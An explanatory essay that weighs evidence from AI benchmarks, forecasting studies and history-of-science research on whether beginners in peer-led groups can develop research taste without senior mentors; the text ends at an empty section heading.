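# Can research taste be developed in peer-led groups without senior mentors?

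## What research taste is and why it is hard to learn

Research taste is the judgment researchers use to decide which problems and experiments are worth their time. There is no formula for these decisions. A chemist choosing between two reactions to study must work for weeks or months before learning whether the choice was a good one. Young scientists have traditionally learned this judgment by working with someone who already has it, usually a doctoral supervisor. Whether a group of beginners could develop it among themselves is an open question, and it has practical importance wherever would-be researchers outnumber the people able to train them.

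Definitions of research taste differ mainly in how broad they are. Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, describes it as, roughly, the ability to choose good problems to work on. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who like Olah studies the inner workings of neural networks, uses the term for the intuitions and judgment behind every open-ended decision in a project. These decisions include which problem to choose, which odd result to pursue, and whether an experiment will separate two hypotheses or end inconclusively. Nanda prefers the broad definition because he thinks that getting better at one of these judgments often helps with the rest. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a test of AI systems' experimental judgment, define taste almost as broadly, as picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, states a condition that the other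 definitions assume, that the judgment has to come before anyone knows the outcome.

Here, "research taste" has Nanda's broad sense. Olah's narrower sense is called strategic taste, the part of research taste used to choose problems and directions. Tactical taste is the part used to choose experiments and interpret their results. *Tastybench: Toward Measuring Research Taste in LLM* compares strategic taste to picking a mountain and tactical taste to choosing how to climb it. Learners often get an answer from an experiment within hours or days, but they may need months or years to find out whether they chose a good problem. Nanda therefore expects people to improve at tactical taste much sooner, and he advises beginners to borrow a problem (by extending a published paper, say) instead of waiting until they can find a good one.

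We also need to distinguish between the people who might teach taste. A senior mentor is an experienced researcher who has a record of choosing and finishing their own projects and who advises a junior researcher. A near-peer is one or two career stages ahead of the learner, such as a postdoc, a late-stage PhD student, or someone who finished the same training programme last year. In a peer-led group, the members are all at about the same early stage, and they choose and criticise their own projects. A group of second-year students that a postdoc joins every week is not peer-led in this sense, even if nobody in it has ever set a research agenda.

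### Where a learner's feedback comes from

Nanda explains why taste is hard to learn by comparing the process to training a neural network. A beginner's intuition resembles an untrained network, full of arbitrary settings, and needs many varied examples. A mentor's verdicts serve as labelled data, because the learner guesses, sees the mentor's answer at once and adjusts. Working on one's own projects is more like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from occasional rewards. This is slow, and a reward at the end of a project doesn't show which of the hundred decisions along the way led to it. Nanda therefore advises learners to predict what their mentor will say before asking, then dig into every mismatch.

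Just as a network trained on wrong labels learns the errors, a student who imitates a mentor perfectly ends up with taste no better than the mentor's. Nanda himself warns that many mentors have poor taste, or taste that suits some other field. So it is worth asking what a learner can learn from each source of feedback.

The outcome of a learner's own project is the only source of feedback that tests the learner's own idea and is under the learner's control. It also takes the most time. Olah estimates that testing an idea properly often takes months, which leaves a researcher with only a few results a year. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas that other people or an AI system had already written up, and each short project took 103 hours on average. At that rate, someone working on nothing else could finish fewer than twenty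 in a working year.

Outcomes can also be hard to interpret. In one of Kanke's cases, AI agents in four separate runs proposed similar tests of whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of equal size. AI reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. Three of the runs had set the threshold for success at a difference of five percentage points and passed it, while the fourth had set it at eight and fell short. A student who looked only at whether each run met its threshold would have drawn opposite lessons from very similar evidence.

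A mentor can rate an idea in minutes, so a learner can collect dozens of ratings. A rating shows whether an experienced person sees an obstacle or remembers somebody trying the same thing in another form, but not how the project would have gone. Si and colleagues had expert scores for each idea from before anyone tried it, and they recruited a new panel to score the finished work blind. A correlation of 1 between the early and later scores would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none. For overall scores, the correlation was 0.16 for the 19 human-written ideas and −0.09 for the 24 AI-written ideas.

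These figures are weaker evidence against mentors' judgment than they look. The samples are small, and both panels' scores were noisy. The raters were strangers reading a proposal, whereas a mentor knows what the student can do and can talk the idea over. The people carrying out the projects also had to keep the core method fixed, when a sensible researcher would have changed course as the results came in. Still, the study makes it hard to treat a score out of ten as a substitute for carrying out the project.

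Published papers are the most accessible source of practice, and the supply is almost unlimited. Nanda suggests reading the introduction, predicting the methods and results, and then reading on to check. But failed projects are seldom published, and papers show what researchers chose to do, not whether it was worth doing. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can anticipate a research community's next papers, notes that closely matching what the community went on to do does not imply better research. Citations do not solve the problem. *Tastybench* ranked papers by how fast they gathered citations and concluded that this measure is flawed. A learner who trains only on published papers may become very good at predicting which research will be popular without learning to judge which is worth doing.

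Learners can also get feedback from ideas that other people try. Olah notes that researchers who brainstorm seriously have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they pursue, and sooner or later another group publishes one of them. That stings, but the learner finds out how the idea turned out without having to test it themselves. These ideas are a biased sample, though, because other people choose the ones that appeal to them. The learner gets no feedback this way on ideas too odd for anyone else to try.

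Finally, peers are available every day, and they don't need any special standing to notice a gap in an argument or an explanation that makes no sense. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, offer some evidence on what such discussion can fix. They asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, argue over their differences in pairs and then score again. Some of the differences came from real disputes about whether a technique would work, while others had simpler causes, such as one person having misread the proposal. Those researchers were experienced, and still far from unanimous, but a beginner can catch a misreading just as well. However, settling a dispute about whether a technique will work takes some memory of how similar attempts ended, and perhaps nobody in a peer-led group has that.

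### When an intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have asked the more general question of when to trust an expert's hunch. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took up this question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had spent his admiring the skill of people like fire commanders. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. Both accept economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation reminds the expert of something that provides the answer.

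If that is right, the environment must be regular enough for the cues to predict what happens next, and the person must have had a fair chance to learn the cues through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Fires are regular enough, because a building about to collapse usually shows signs of it. Chess meets both conditions, but strong players still need about a decade to build their stock of patterns, which one estimate puts at 50,000 to 100,000. Long-range political forecasting does not meet both conditions. The experts in Philip Tetlock's fifteen-year study had plenty of education and experience but predicted no better than untrained newspaper readers.

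The nearest evidence on the regularity of problem selection concerns a simpler question. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which of two ideas from published papers on language processing had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority verdict was right for 48.9% of them, about what guessing would achieve. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4% of the same pairs right, and 77% of a larger test set that also covered other fields. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports almost the same accuracy, 77.1%, from a much smaller model trained on a similar task.

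The test pairs in Wen's study all included an idea newer than anything in the model's training, so there seem to be regularities to learn, which the researchers had not learned. Forty-five pairs is a small test, and the experts' true accuracy could easily be some way above or below half. But the result fits a pattern that Kahneman and Klein describe. When cues are weak, people struggle to detect them and apply them inconsistently, and a statistical procedure does better by being consistent.

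It is less clear whether the same holds for choosing problems. Researchers can test which of two methods scores higher, but they may not know for years whether either was worth inventing. The cues are also probably faint. Kahneman and Klein point out that public information cannot reveal which share is a bargain, because the price would already reflect it. Similarly, if everyone could see that a research problem was both important and easy, someone would presumably have solved it. The analogy is loose, because neglected problems have no market price and researchers do know things their rivals do not, but it suggests that the obvious signs of a good problem will be the least useful.

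Feedback on research taste is more clearly inadequate. It is neither rapid nor unequivocal, because a researcher sees only a few outcomes a year and each can be read in several ways. Worse, it can mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, whose best example is an early twentieth-century physician who often predicted correctly which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made the hunches come true. A laboratory head who gives favoured ideas the best students and the most computing time runs a milder version of the same risk, as does a peer-led group that puts its effort into whatever its most confident member likes.

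Tactical taste does much better in this comparison, at least in fields where experiments are quick. Kahneman and Klein hold that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that people are skilled at some tasks in their field and not others. Auditors, for instance, may be expert with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting fraud. People cannot easily tell where their own skill stops, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Senior mentors and beginners alike may gain confidence from experiments that go well every week, then bring it to choosing problems, where it is much less justified. Nanda sees the same thing in novices, who tend to feel conviction long before they have good judgment.

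A senior mentor has seen far more projects end than a student has, including other people's, and probably has better strategic taste as a result. But the mentor has seen far fewer projects end than a chess master has studied positions, so the advantage is probably smaller than the mentor's confidence suggests.

### Olah's exercises, and who can run them

Olah suggests making up for the shortage of feedback by accepting far more feedback of lower quality. He proposes five exercises that researchers can do instead of carrying out an idea. He calls his note rough, offers no measurements, and says only that exercises like these seem to have helped him and, occasionally, people he mentored.

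One of the five requires a mentor. The learner writes a list of research ideas, a mentor the learner respects rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss any ideas they still disagree about after reflection. Peers can copy the procedure, and the discussion may well be useful, but the ratings would then come from people who have seen the outcomes of no more projects than the learner has.

Another exercise needs senior people, but only for an hour at a time. The learner interviews researchers about why they work on the problems they do and how they pick them. The obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words and others normally learn by working alongside them. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned the nurses about specific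 incidents and identified a range of cues, some of them absent from the medical literature, which went into a training programme for new nurses. An interviewer might therefore learn more about research taste by asking "why did you drop that project in March?" than by asking for a philosophy of research. However, the nurses had developed their skill with plentiful feedback, and a researcher's account of how they choose problems may contain superstition as well as useful cues.

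A peer-led group can run the remaining three alone:

- **Watching other people try one's ideas**, and comparing the results with what one expected. A group has an advantage here, since a pooled list of ideas will meet its match in the literature more often than one person's list. The expectations have to be on paper beforehand, or memory will improve them.
- **Reading the history of science**, and asking why some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored.
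- **Criticising one's own taste and that of one's community**, which includes stating the strongest version of what a rival school believes. Olah warns that collaborators and advisers shape a person's taste heavily, so a group whose members all learned the subject in the same place will find this one hard to do honestly.

Kahneman and Klein also describe a technique that suits such groups, the premortem. A team describes its plan and then imagines that the project has been a disaster. Everyone takes two minutes to write down why, and the facilitator collects reasons from each person, starting with the leader. This brings out doubts that people tend to keep to themselves once a group has committed to a plan, but only if someone present knows enough to have them.

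No exercise replaces doing research. Olah says that taste does not develop in a vacuum, and he recommends that people who have been waiting for the perfect problem help with somebody else's project or run short projects of their own.

Olah also prints replies from researchers who disagree with the premise that mentors' opinions are worth chasing. Christian Szegedy, a deep learning researcher, writes that most of his errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas everyone called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov, a computer scientist, advises students not to listen to established researchers at all, because those researchers have agendas of their own and graduate school is the one place where a person may fail as often as necessary. (He adds, cheerfully, that the advice can be used against itself.)

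Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's view but warns of survivorship bias. Szegedy remembers good ideas that criticism nearly stopped, but there is no record of the bad ideas it did stop, or of the people who ignored sound advice and got nowhere. Olah suspects that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, though others would thrive. Still, Olah's own list of failures supports a weaker form of Szegedy's objection. He describes students who adapt their interests to suit their adviser, and who end up with compromises instead of good ideas and with little chance to exercise their own taste. In giving feedback, a senior mentor can also take away the decisions that the feedback was meant to improve.

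Both halves of this problem are acute in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Feedback is unusually poor because, as Baig and colleagues observe, the research often concerns risks from systems that do not exist yet, and no experiment today can settle whether such work was well chosen. The field also has few senior researchers. A single cohort of MATS, a fellowship for new safety researchers, has places for about 120 people under about 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, and in its summer 2026 round some 600 applicants reached the third stage of selection for empirical research alone. Most of those applicants will not get a place and would have to learn taste elsewhere.

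## Tests of research taste and how far experts agree

If experienced researchers would give the same student opposite advice, or would agree on advice that later proves wrong, peer groups lose less by not having a mentor's judgment than they might think. Researchers have begun to measure how much experts agree and how often they are right, mostly since 2025 and mostly in AI.

### How TASTE measures agreement

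The most detailed evidence on agreement comes from TASTE, which Baig and colleagues released in August 2026 to test whether AI models share researchers' preferences. They began with 93 project proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to a four-month fellowship at Anthropic, an AI company. They used a language model to generate questions that might have prompted these proposals, and added some questions of their own. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in all.

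Ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals. Those at the lower end of that range are closer to near-peers than to senior mentors, so TASTE shows how consistent advice would be from people a little ahead of beginners. It cannot show directly what beginners lack, because no beginners scored the same proposals.

For each question, four researchers independently gave each of the three proposals an overall score from 1 to 5 and marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. A 1 meant typical AI output, a 3 meant an idea that a research fellow might pitch over lunch, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. The researchers then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements. Afterward, both partners revised their scores, but they did not have to agree. In one conversation, a researcher defended a proposal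 as a simple first step, while her partner thought it lacked novelty, and both kept their original rankings.

Splitting the four into pairs provides an outside check. Baig and colleagues counted how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not heard the conversation. Coin tossing would match half the time. For proposals that answered the same question, the results were:

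| Judgments counted | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Weak confidence | 56% | 46% |
| Medium confidence | 49% | 42% |
| Strong confidence | 59% | 68% |
| Strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 46% | 83% |

### What discussion did and what filtering did

Baig and colleagues report that their method raised agreement from 53% to 68%, but the first figure covers all judgments before discussion and the second covers only the confident ones after it. Discussion without this filter did not bring partners closer to the other pair, and agreement went from 53% to 49%. Keeping only the confident judgments, without discussion, raised agreement from 53% to 59%. Agreement reached 68% only when discussion and filtering were combined.

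Conversation may explain those last nine points. Baig and colleagues took the confident judgments from before discussion and averaged each score with the partner's, which adds a second opinion without any talking. Agreement was 57%, no better than before, so partners may have learned something from each other's reasons that the scores alone did not contain.

However, these figures rest on between 44 and 76 comparisons each, and a nine-point difference between samples that small could easily be chance. The researchers also rated their confidence again after talking, so the 59% and the 68% describe different sets of judgments. Discussion may have improved some opinions, or it may have shown people which ones they could not defend. Either would be useful to a peer-led group, because learning which of its views are shaky helps even if those views are no better on average.

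The 77% agreement on the final benchmark was measured after more filtering. Baig and colleagues added pairs of proposals written for different questions, kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs. Two points is the difference between a fellow's lunchtime idea and a full-time researcher's good one, so the 77% measures how often experienced people agree on fairly easy cases, and they still disagree on nearly one in four.

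The estimate is also uncertain, because alternative ways of choosing which pairs to drop gave figures from 70% to 82%. Two of the ten researchers supplied the reference answer for 65 of the 92 pairs, so the benchmark mostly measures how far others share those two people's preferences. However, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs that allowed a stricter comparison, in which one outside researcher had scored both proposals.

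A language model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded conversations by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 5% they differed over how far a proposal had to answer the question. Peers could resolve most of these disagreements. Another 9% arose because one researcher did not know of earlier work, which a literature search can partly fix. But 23% came from different expectations about matters such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. On these points a mentor's opinion is one defensible view among several, and a student with only one mentor may never discover this.

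Baig and colleagues describe the 77% as the accuracy of expert researchers, but nobody carried out the proposals, so we don't know who was right. People who trained in the same small field may agree because they have good judgment or because they have picked up the same fashions, and we cannot tell which from TASTE.

### A taste test for MATS applicants

MATS tried to measure research taste in its summer 2026 round by asking 393 applicants for empirical research to evaluate a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. In an analysis with no named author, MATS then checked how their scores related to being on any mentor group's ranked list of people to accept.

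The test's reported AUC (area under the curve) is 0.634. This is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked had a higher test score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked, with ties counting as half. A useless test would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1. The 95% confidence interval is 0.570 to 0.694, so the test did better than chance, but not by much. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants in the test's top tier and 12% of those in the bottom tier.

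The general application score, which combines research skills, technical ability and soft skills, predicted mentors' choices about as well as the test did for the same people, with an AUC of 0.624. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.03, so the test seems to capture something that the rest of the application does not, and the two together should predict mentors' choices better than either alone.

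That something may be taste, but it may also be familiarity with how safety researchers talk, or skill at written exercises. Twenty-four applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4. MATS says mentors disregarded those applicants' scores, which suggests that mentors could see the scores when they made their lists. If so, the test partly predicts a decision that its scores influenced.

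More importantly, the outcome is which applicants mentors chose, and a test that predicts this well could still be poor at predicting who will do good research. In a wider review of its selection process, MATS (2026) found this problem with a coding test, whose scores predicted admission in three cohorts but had no correlation with mentors' later evaluations of the fellows. The summer cohort had only just begun when MATS produced the review in May 2026, so nobody could check whether the taste test does better.

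Even those evaluations may not isolate taste. MATS found that mentors' ratings of four separate qualities were positively correlated, possibly because each mentor formed one overall impression and rated every quality to match.

### Do experts predict results?

Experts look worse in studies that compare their judgments with outcomes. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the specialists' majority verdicts were no better than guesswork, though individual specialists voted with their majority 75.1% of the time. That is only somewhat more agreement than chance would produce. A majority of five always includes at least three voters, so five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time. The specialists did share a mild preference beyond that, but it favored the wrong idea as often as the right one.

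One such preference may be for mathematics. Wen and colleagues found that the specialists often chose the more mathematically complex idea in a pair even when it had done worse.

The study also found no specialist who was clearly better than the others. Wen and colleagues picked the most accurate specialist on each of five topics after seeing the results, and these specialists averaged 60%. Each topic had only 6 to 12 pairs, so the best of five people guessing independently would usually do at least that well by luck.

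Si and colleagues found almost no relation between experts' scores for ideas and later scores for the finished projects. In their comments, reviewers who read only the proposal often assumed that the method would work and asked how exciting that would be. Those who read the finished paper asked whether the method had worked, and noticed missing comparisons, poor metrics and high costs.

The average overall score of AI-written ideas fell from 5.4 out of 10 to 3.4 after the change, while that of human-written ideas fell from 4.6 to 4.0. One AI-written proposal had won praise for its plan to collect ratings from native speakers of several languages. The person carrying it out used an automatic judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper marked that as a weakness. A mentor who knew the budget might have foreseen this substitution, and so might any student who had tried to recruit native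 speakers.

Economists have tested more directly whether seniority helps. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academics and non-experts to forecast how hard people would work at a simple task under 15 treatments, including various piece rates and psychological incentives. Among the academics, accuracy did not correlate with rank, citations, field, or experience with that kind of experiment. The academics as a group forecast better than the non-experts, but their advantage disappeared when DellaVigna and Pope scored only whether forecasters had put the treatments in the right order. Ordering is closer to what research taste requires, since a researcher deciding what to try mainly needs to know which option is better.

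DellaVigna and Pope later varied the task and the participants, and asked 70 behavioural experts, along with economics PhD students and people who had done the tasks, to predict how much the results would change. The results were similar across versions. In Chicago Booth's *Why experts are often bad predicting test results*, Pope says experts have "at best, a mixed record" at making such predictions. According to the article, academics rely on them when they advise students.

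The pattern holds across a much wider range of studies. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed forecasts for 100 projects and found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field made no difference. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. In the 2018 experiment, confidence had been a useful sign of accuracy, so the relationship may depend on the setting. The 2025 finding still raises a concern about TASTE, which relies on confident judgments, although its researchers had discussed theirs with someone first.

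DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that the same people tended to forecast well across studies. So forecasting skill exists, but a person's title and field are poor guides to who has it. These results come from forecasts of other people's social science experiments. A professor who forecasts no better than a student may still know much more about which questions matter, which no study here measures.

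A record of past results may help more than seniority does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), researchers at Amazon and four universities used more than 2,600 records of real experiments to test how well language models predict which changes to an AI system would improve it. Giving a model the lessons of earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the results by 0.27. This could help more than switching models.

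If people are similar in this respect, a good log of what others have tried could give a peer-led group part of what a mentor remembers. Few groups could produce such a log themselves, because the experiments behind those records used more than 171,000 hours on high-end AI chips.

### Choosing experiments

Tactical taste is easier to test because results arrive in hours. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal measures how well a person or an AI model chooses experiments for a problem set in advance. Its eight tasks come from AI development, such as improving the data used to train a language model, and each has a numerical score to improve. The participant describes an experiment in words, a separate AI agent writes the code, runs it and reports back, and the participant decides what to try next. This continues until the participant has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours have passed. Everyone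 uses the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill should matter little.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before attempting the tasks. They measure taste by how little computing time a participant needs to match the best human attempt at each task. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach some score and a participant reaches it in 20, the participant has twice the taste. The best AI model, Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). On problems of this kind, then, learners need not rely on a senior mentor for good advice about experiments.

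How the strongest human experts worked is at least as relevant to peers. In their first experiment they measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and they later disregarded any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. The human experts also typically changed one thing at a time. A beginner can learn these rules in an afternoon, and group members can check whether others follow them. Jaffe and Sherburn did not compare senior researchers with juniors, so we cannot tell how much of the experts' performance came from habits like these and how much from knowledge that takes years to acquire.

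TasteVal does not test strategic taste, since the participants never choose the problem. They are also shown how their work will be scored, whereas most researchers have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. Jaffe and Sherburn imitated this on four tasks by hiding the scoring method from two AI models, which then had to build their own measures. The models used computing time about half as efficiently, though with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts' final submissions were also fairly conventional, with 72% combining components from the literature, 20% following a known recipe, and none containing a newly invented component.

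### When peers pool their judgments

A peer-led group can combine its members' opinions even if none of them has a mentor's judgment. DellaVigna and Pope found that the average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Whether beginners would gain as much depends on how good and how independent their judgments are.

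Suppose three peers vote on which of two projects will turn out better. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, which is better than any single member.

If each is right only 45% of the time, the same sum gives 0.091 + 0.334 = 0.425, or about 43%, so the group does worse than its members. Adding people strengthens the group's tendency to be right or wrong. Seven independent peers reach 71% if each is right 60% of the time, but fall to 39% if each is right 45% of the time.

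Real peers don't judge independently, because they read the same papers and often learned the subject from the same course. If the three 60% peers share one opinion on half of all questions and judge independently on the other half, their majority is right 0.5 × 0.600 + 0.5 × 0.648 = 62.4% of the time, which is half the gain they would get from voting independently. If they always share one opinion, their majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single peer.

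Nobody has measured how often beginners are right about which problems to choose. If they do no better than chance, like Wen's specialists, voting won't make their choices any better. Peers have better prospects when predicting the results of experiments, because they can find out within days whether their forecasts beat chance. They can keep their forecasts somewhat independent by writing them down before anyone speaks, as the TASTE researchers did with their scores. After a few dozen experiments, the record would also show whose forecasts deserve more weight, and the best forecaster may not be the most senior or the most confident member.

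## What happens when senior scientists are missing

Seniority is a poor predictor of who will forecast an experiment's result correctly, yet many eminent scientists credit their success to the person who trained them. They can still be right if mentors pass on something that forecasting accuracy doesn't measure. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of what that might be.

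### The case for apprenticeship

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi argued that written instructions cannot teach a skill that nobody can specify in detail. A learner has to watch and copy a master, and in doing so picks up rules that the master follows without knowing it. Polanyi recalled a machine for blowing light bulbs, imported into Hungary, that failed for a year to produce a single flawless bulb while an identical machine worked well in Germany. He thought that research skills also spread largely from master to learner. Universities all over the world taught the contents of science successfully, but he doubted that research centres outside Europe would have made much progress if young scientists had not served apprenticeships in Europe and European scientists had not emigrated.

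In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi extended the argument to choosing problems. He started from a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. If you know what you are looking for, you have no problem to solve, and if you don't, you cannot expect to find it. Polanyi answered that a scientist who sees a good problem already senses something hidden that they cannot yet state. If he was right, strategic taste is tacit from the start, and a checklist of what makes a good problem will leave out most of it.

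In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how tacit knowledge spreads by following British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had recently announced. The design looked simple and the details were in print, but Collins found no team that had built a working laser from written sources alone. The teams that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone whose laser already worked. Advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

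Part of the trouble was that the people with working lasers did not know which features mattered. Collins later gave the example of the wiring, where some of the leads had to be short. Early builders who closely copied a working machine got this right before anyone understood that it was important, so no article could have warned readers about it.

In the laser study, which people often cite in favour of apprenticeship, scientists learned from colleagues at other laboratories, not from senior mentors. These colleagues were useful because they had built the laser, so a near-peer who had finished one the month before would have done just as well. It was also easy to tell whose advice was worth having, because a laser either works or doesn't. This suggests that peers can learn experimental technique from one another. It offers less support for learning strategic taste this way, because nearly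 everyone who has chosen several problems and seen how they turned out is senior.

The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman came closer to studying strategic taste in *Scientific Elite* (1977), for which she interviewed 41 Nobel laureates in the United States. Of the 92 laureates who had done their prizewinning research there by 1972, 48 had worked under an older laureate as students, postdocs or junior collaborators. Laureates she interviewed said that the facts they had learned from their masters mattered least, and one remarked that there were always people around who knew more than his master. They valued learning how a first-rate scientist thinks, which problems are important, what counts as a good solution, and how harshly to judge their own work.

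### Did the masters teach them or pick them?

Laureates who trained laureates may have taught them well, or they may have had the best students to begin with. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* summarises Zuckerman's interviews, noting that most of the laureates had been quite selective about their mentor and had generally worked with that mentor before either had won the prize. So these students could recognise an outstanding scientist who did not yet have a Nobel Prize, and they may have had good taste before their apprenticeship began.

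Selection alone can produce a line of prizewinning teachers and students. Suppose that 100 students in a class of 1,000 are exceptional and have a 5% chance of winning a major prize whoever trains them, while the other 900 have a 0.1% chance. A famous laboratory takes 20 students, 15 of them exceptional. On average, 3.8% of its students will win prizes, compared with 0.5% of everyone else, which makes them seven times as likely to win even though the laboratory has taught them nothing. Laureates can also help their former students by nominating them, since the Nobel committees invite past winners to propose candidates.

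In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) used records of 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics to try to separate the effect of a mentor's teaching from the effect of attracting better students. They matched each mentor who would later win a scientific prize with mentors who never won one but had a similar record at that stage on 11 measures, including citations, publications, number of students and university rank. Students choosing between these mentors would have seen little difference in their records, so the two groups should have attracted students of similar ability.

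The students looked alike at first. About 5% of each group got their first job at a top-tier university, and IQ scores for a sample of them did not differ significantly. Yet the protégés of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely as the other students to win a prize themselves and 4.4 times as likely to be elected to the US National Academy of Sciences. When Ma and colleagues controlled for other influences, such as the protégé's own citations and coauthors, these ratios fell to 2.1 and 1.4.

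Even the smaller ratios may reflect a mentor's reputation and connections rather than taste. Those are an obvious explanation if two scientists have equally influential papers but the one with the celebrated mentor is twice as likely to win a prize. Ma and colleagues found almost the same raw ratios among protégés who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize, so it is unlikely that students had simply anticipated the prize. However, a mentor who wins a prize can still help a student who left long before.

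The timing of success is more suggestive. For about ten years after graduation, the protégés of future prizewinners had weaker records than the others, averaging 28 citations a year against 37, but they later overtook them. If future prizewinners had merely attracted more talented students, the talent would probably have shown earlier. We would expect a late rise if they had taught their students to choose ambitious problems that take years to produce results, though the study didn't measure how the students chose.

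Ma and colleagues also found that protégés did better when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote a smaller share of their papers with that mentor. Brian Uzzi, one of the study's three authors, told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that mentees have to use their mentor's tacit knowledge to do original work. On this view, a mentor's taste applies even to problems the mentor never studied, and a student who only continues the mentor's programme wastes it.

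A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that people with long, successful careers write many papers after leaving their mentors, which shrinks the share they wrote together. However, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, found that life scientists whose publications resembled their mentors' were more likely to stay in academia and train students of their own. The two results are compatible, because continuing a mentor's work may be a good way to get a job even if it is a poor way to win a prize. Liénard and colleagues also found that trainees with two mentors were more likely to continue in research if the mentors' work differed.

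### Students who lost their professors

A fairer test would take good professors away from some students for reasons unrelated to the students. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. Within two years about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors had lost their posts, including Richard Courant and John von Neumann. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and Berlin lost 5 of its 13, while many departments lost nobody.

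In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals to measure how much professors matter to doctoral students. The study covers all 690 students who received a mathematics PhD from a German university between 1923 and 1938 and follows their careers for decades. Waldinger scored each professor by the citations to papers they published in leading journals between 1925 and 1932, divided by eight to give a yearly figure. A professor with two such papers, cited ten times and six times, would score (10 + 6) / 8 = 2. A department's faculty quality is the average score of its professors, and it changes only when a professor arrives or leaves.

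Better departments attract better students, so comparing Göttingen's graduates with those of a weaker university would be a poor way to measure the effect of teaching. Waldinger instead compared each department with itself before and after 1933, and used departments without dismissals to estimate what would have happened anyway. The estimate uses only the change in department quality that the dismissals caused. The method assumes that students' results would have followed the same trend in both sets of departments without the dismissals, and Waldinger reports several checks that support this assumption.

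| Outcome for the student | Average | Effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is a little more than half the average, which is very large for a change in which professors were in the department. This is the best evidence in favour of senior mentors, because it largely removes the problem of selection. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated quickly, and those who stayed could not use university resources, so they could hardly have kept supervising unofficially.

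It is still not clear what the students lost. An eminent professor may suggest a good problem, catch an error, run a seminar that draws visitors, or write the recommendation letter that secures a job. Becoming a full professor surely depends on the letter as well as the research. Publishing a dissertation in a top journal and lifetime citations are closer measures of the quality of the work, but they do not separate skill at choosing problems from skill at solving them. The students also still had people to learn from. Even Göttingen kept seven of its professors, and postdocs and older students can teach too, so Waldinger measured the difference between having stronger and weaker senior mathematicians. The effect of having none could be larger, and his study does not measure how much of it a good group of peers would make up.

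### Professors who lost their colleagues

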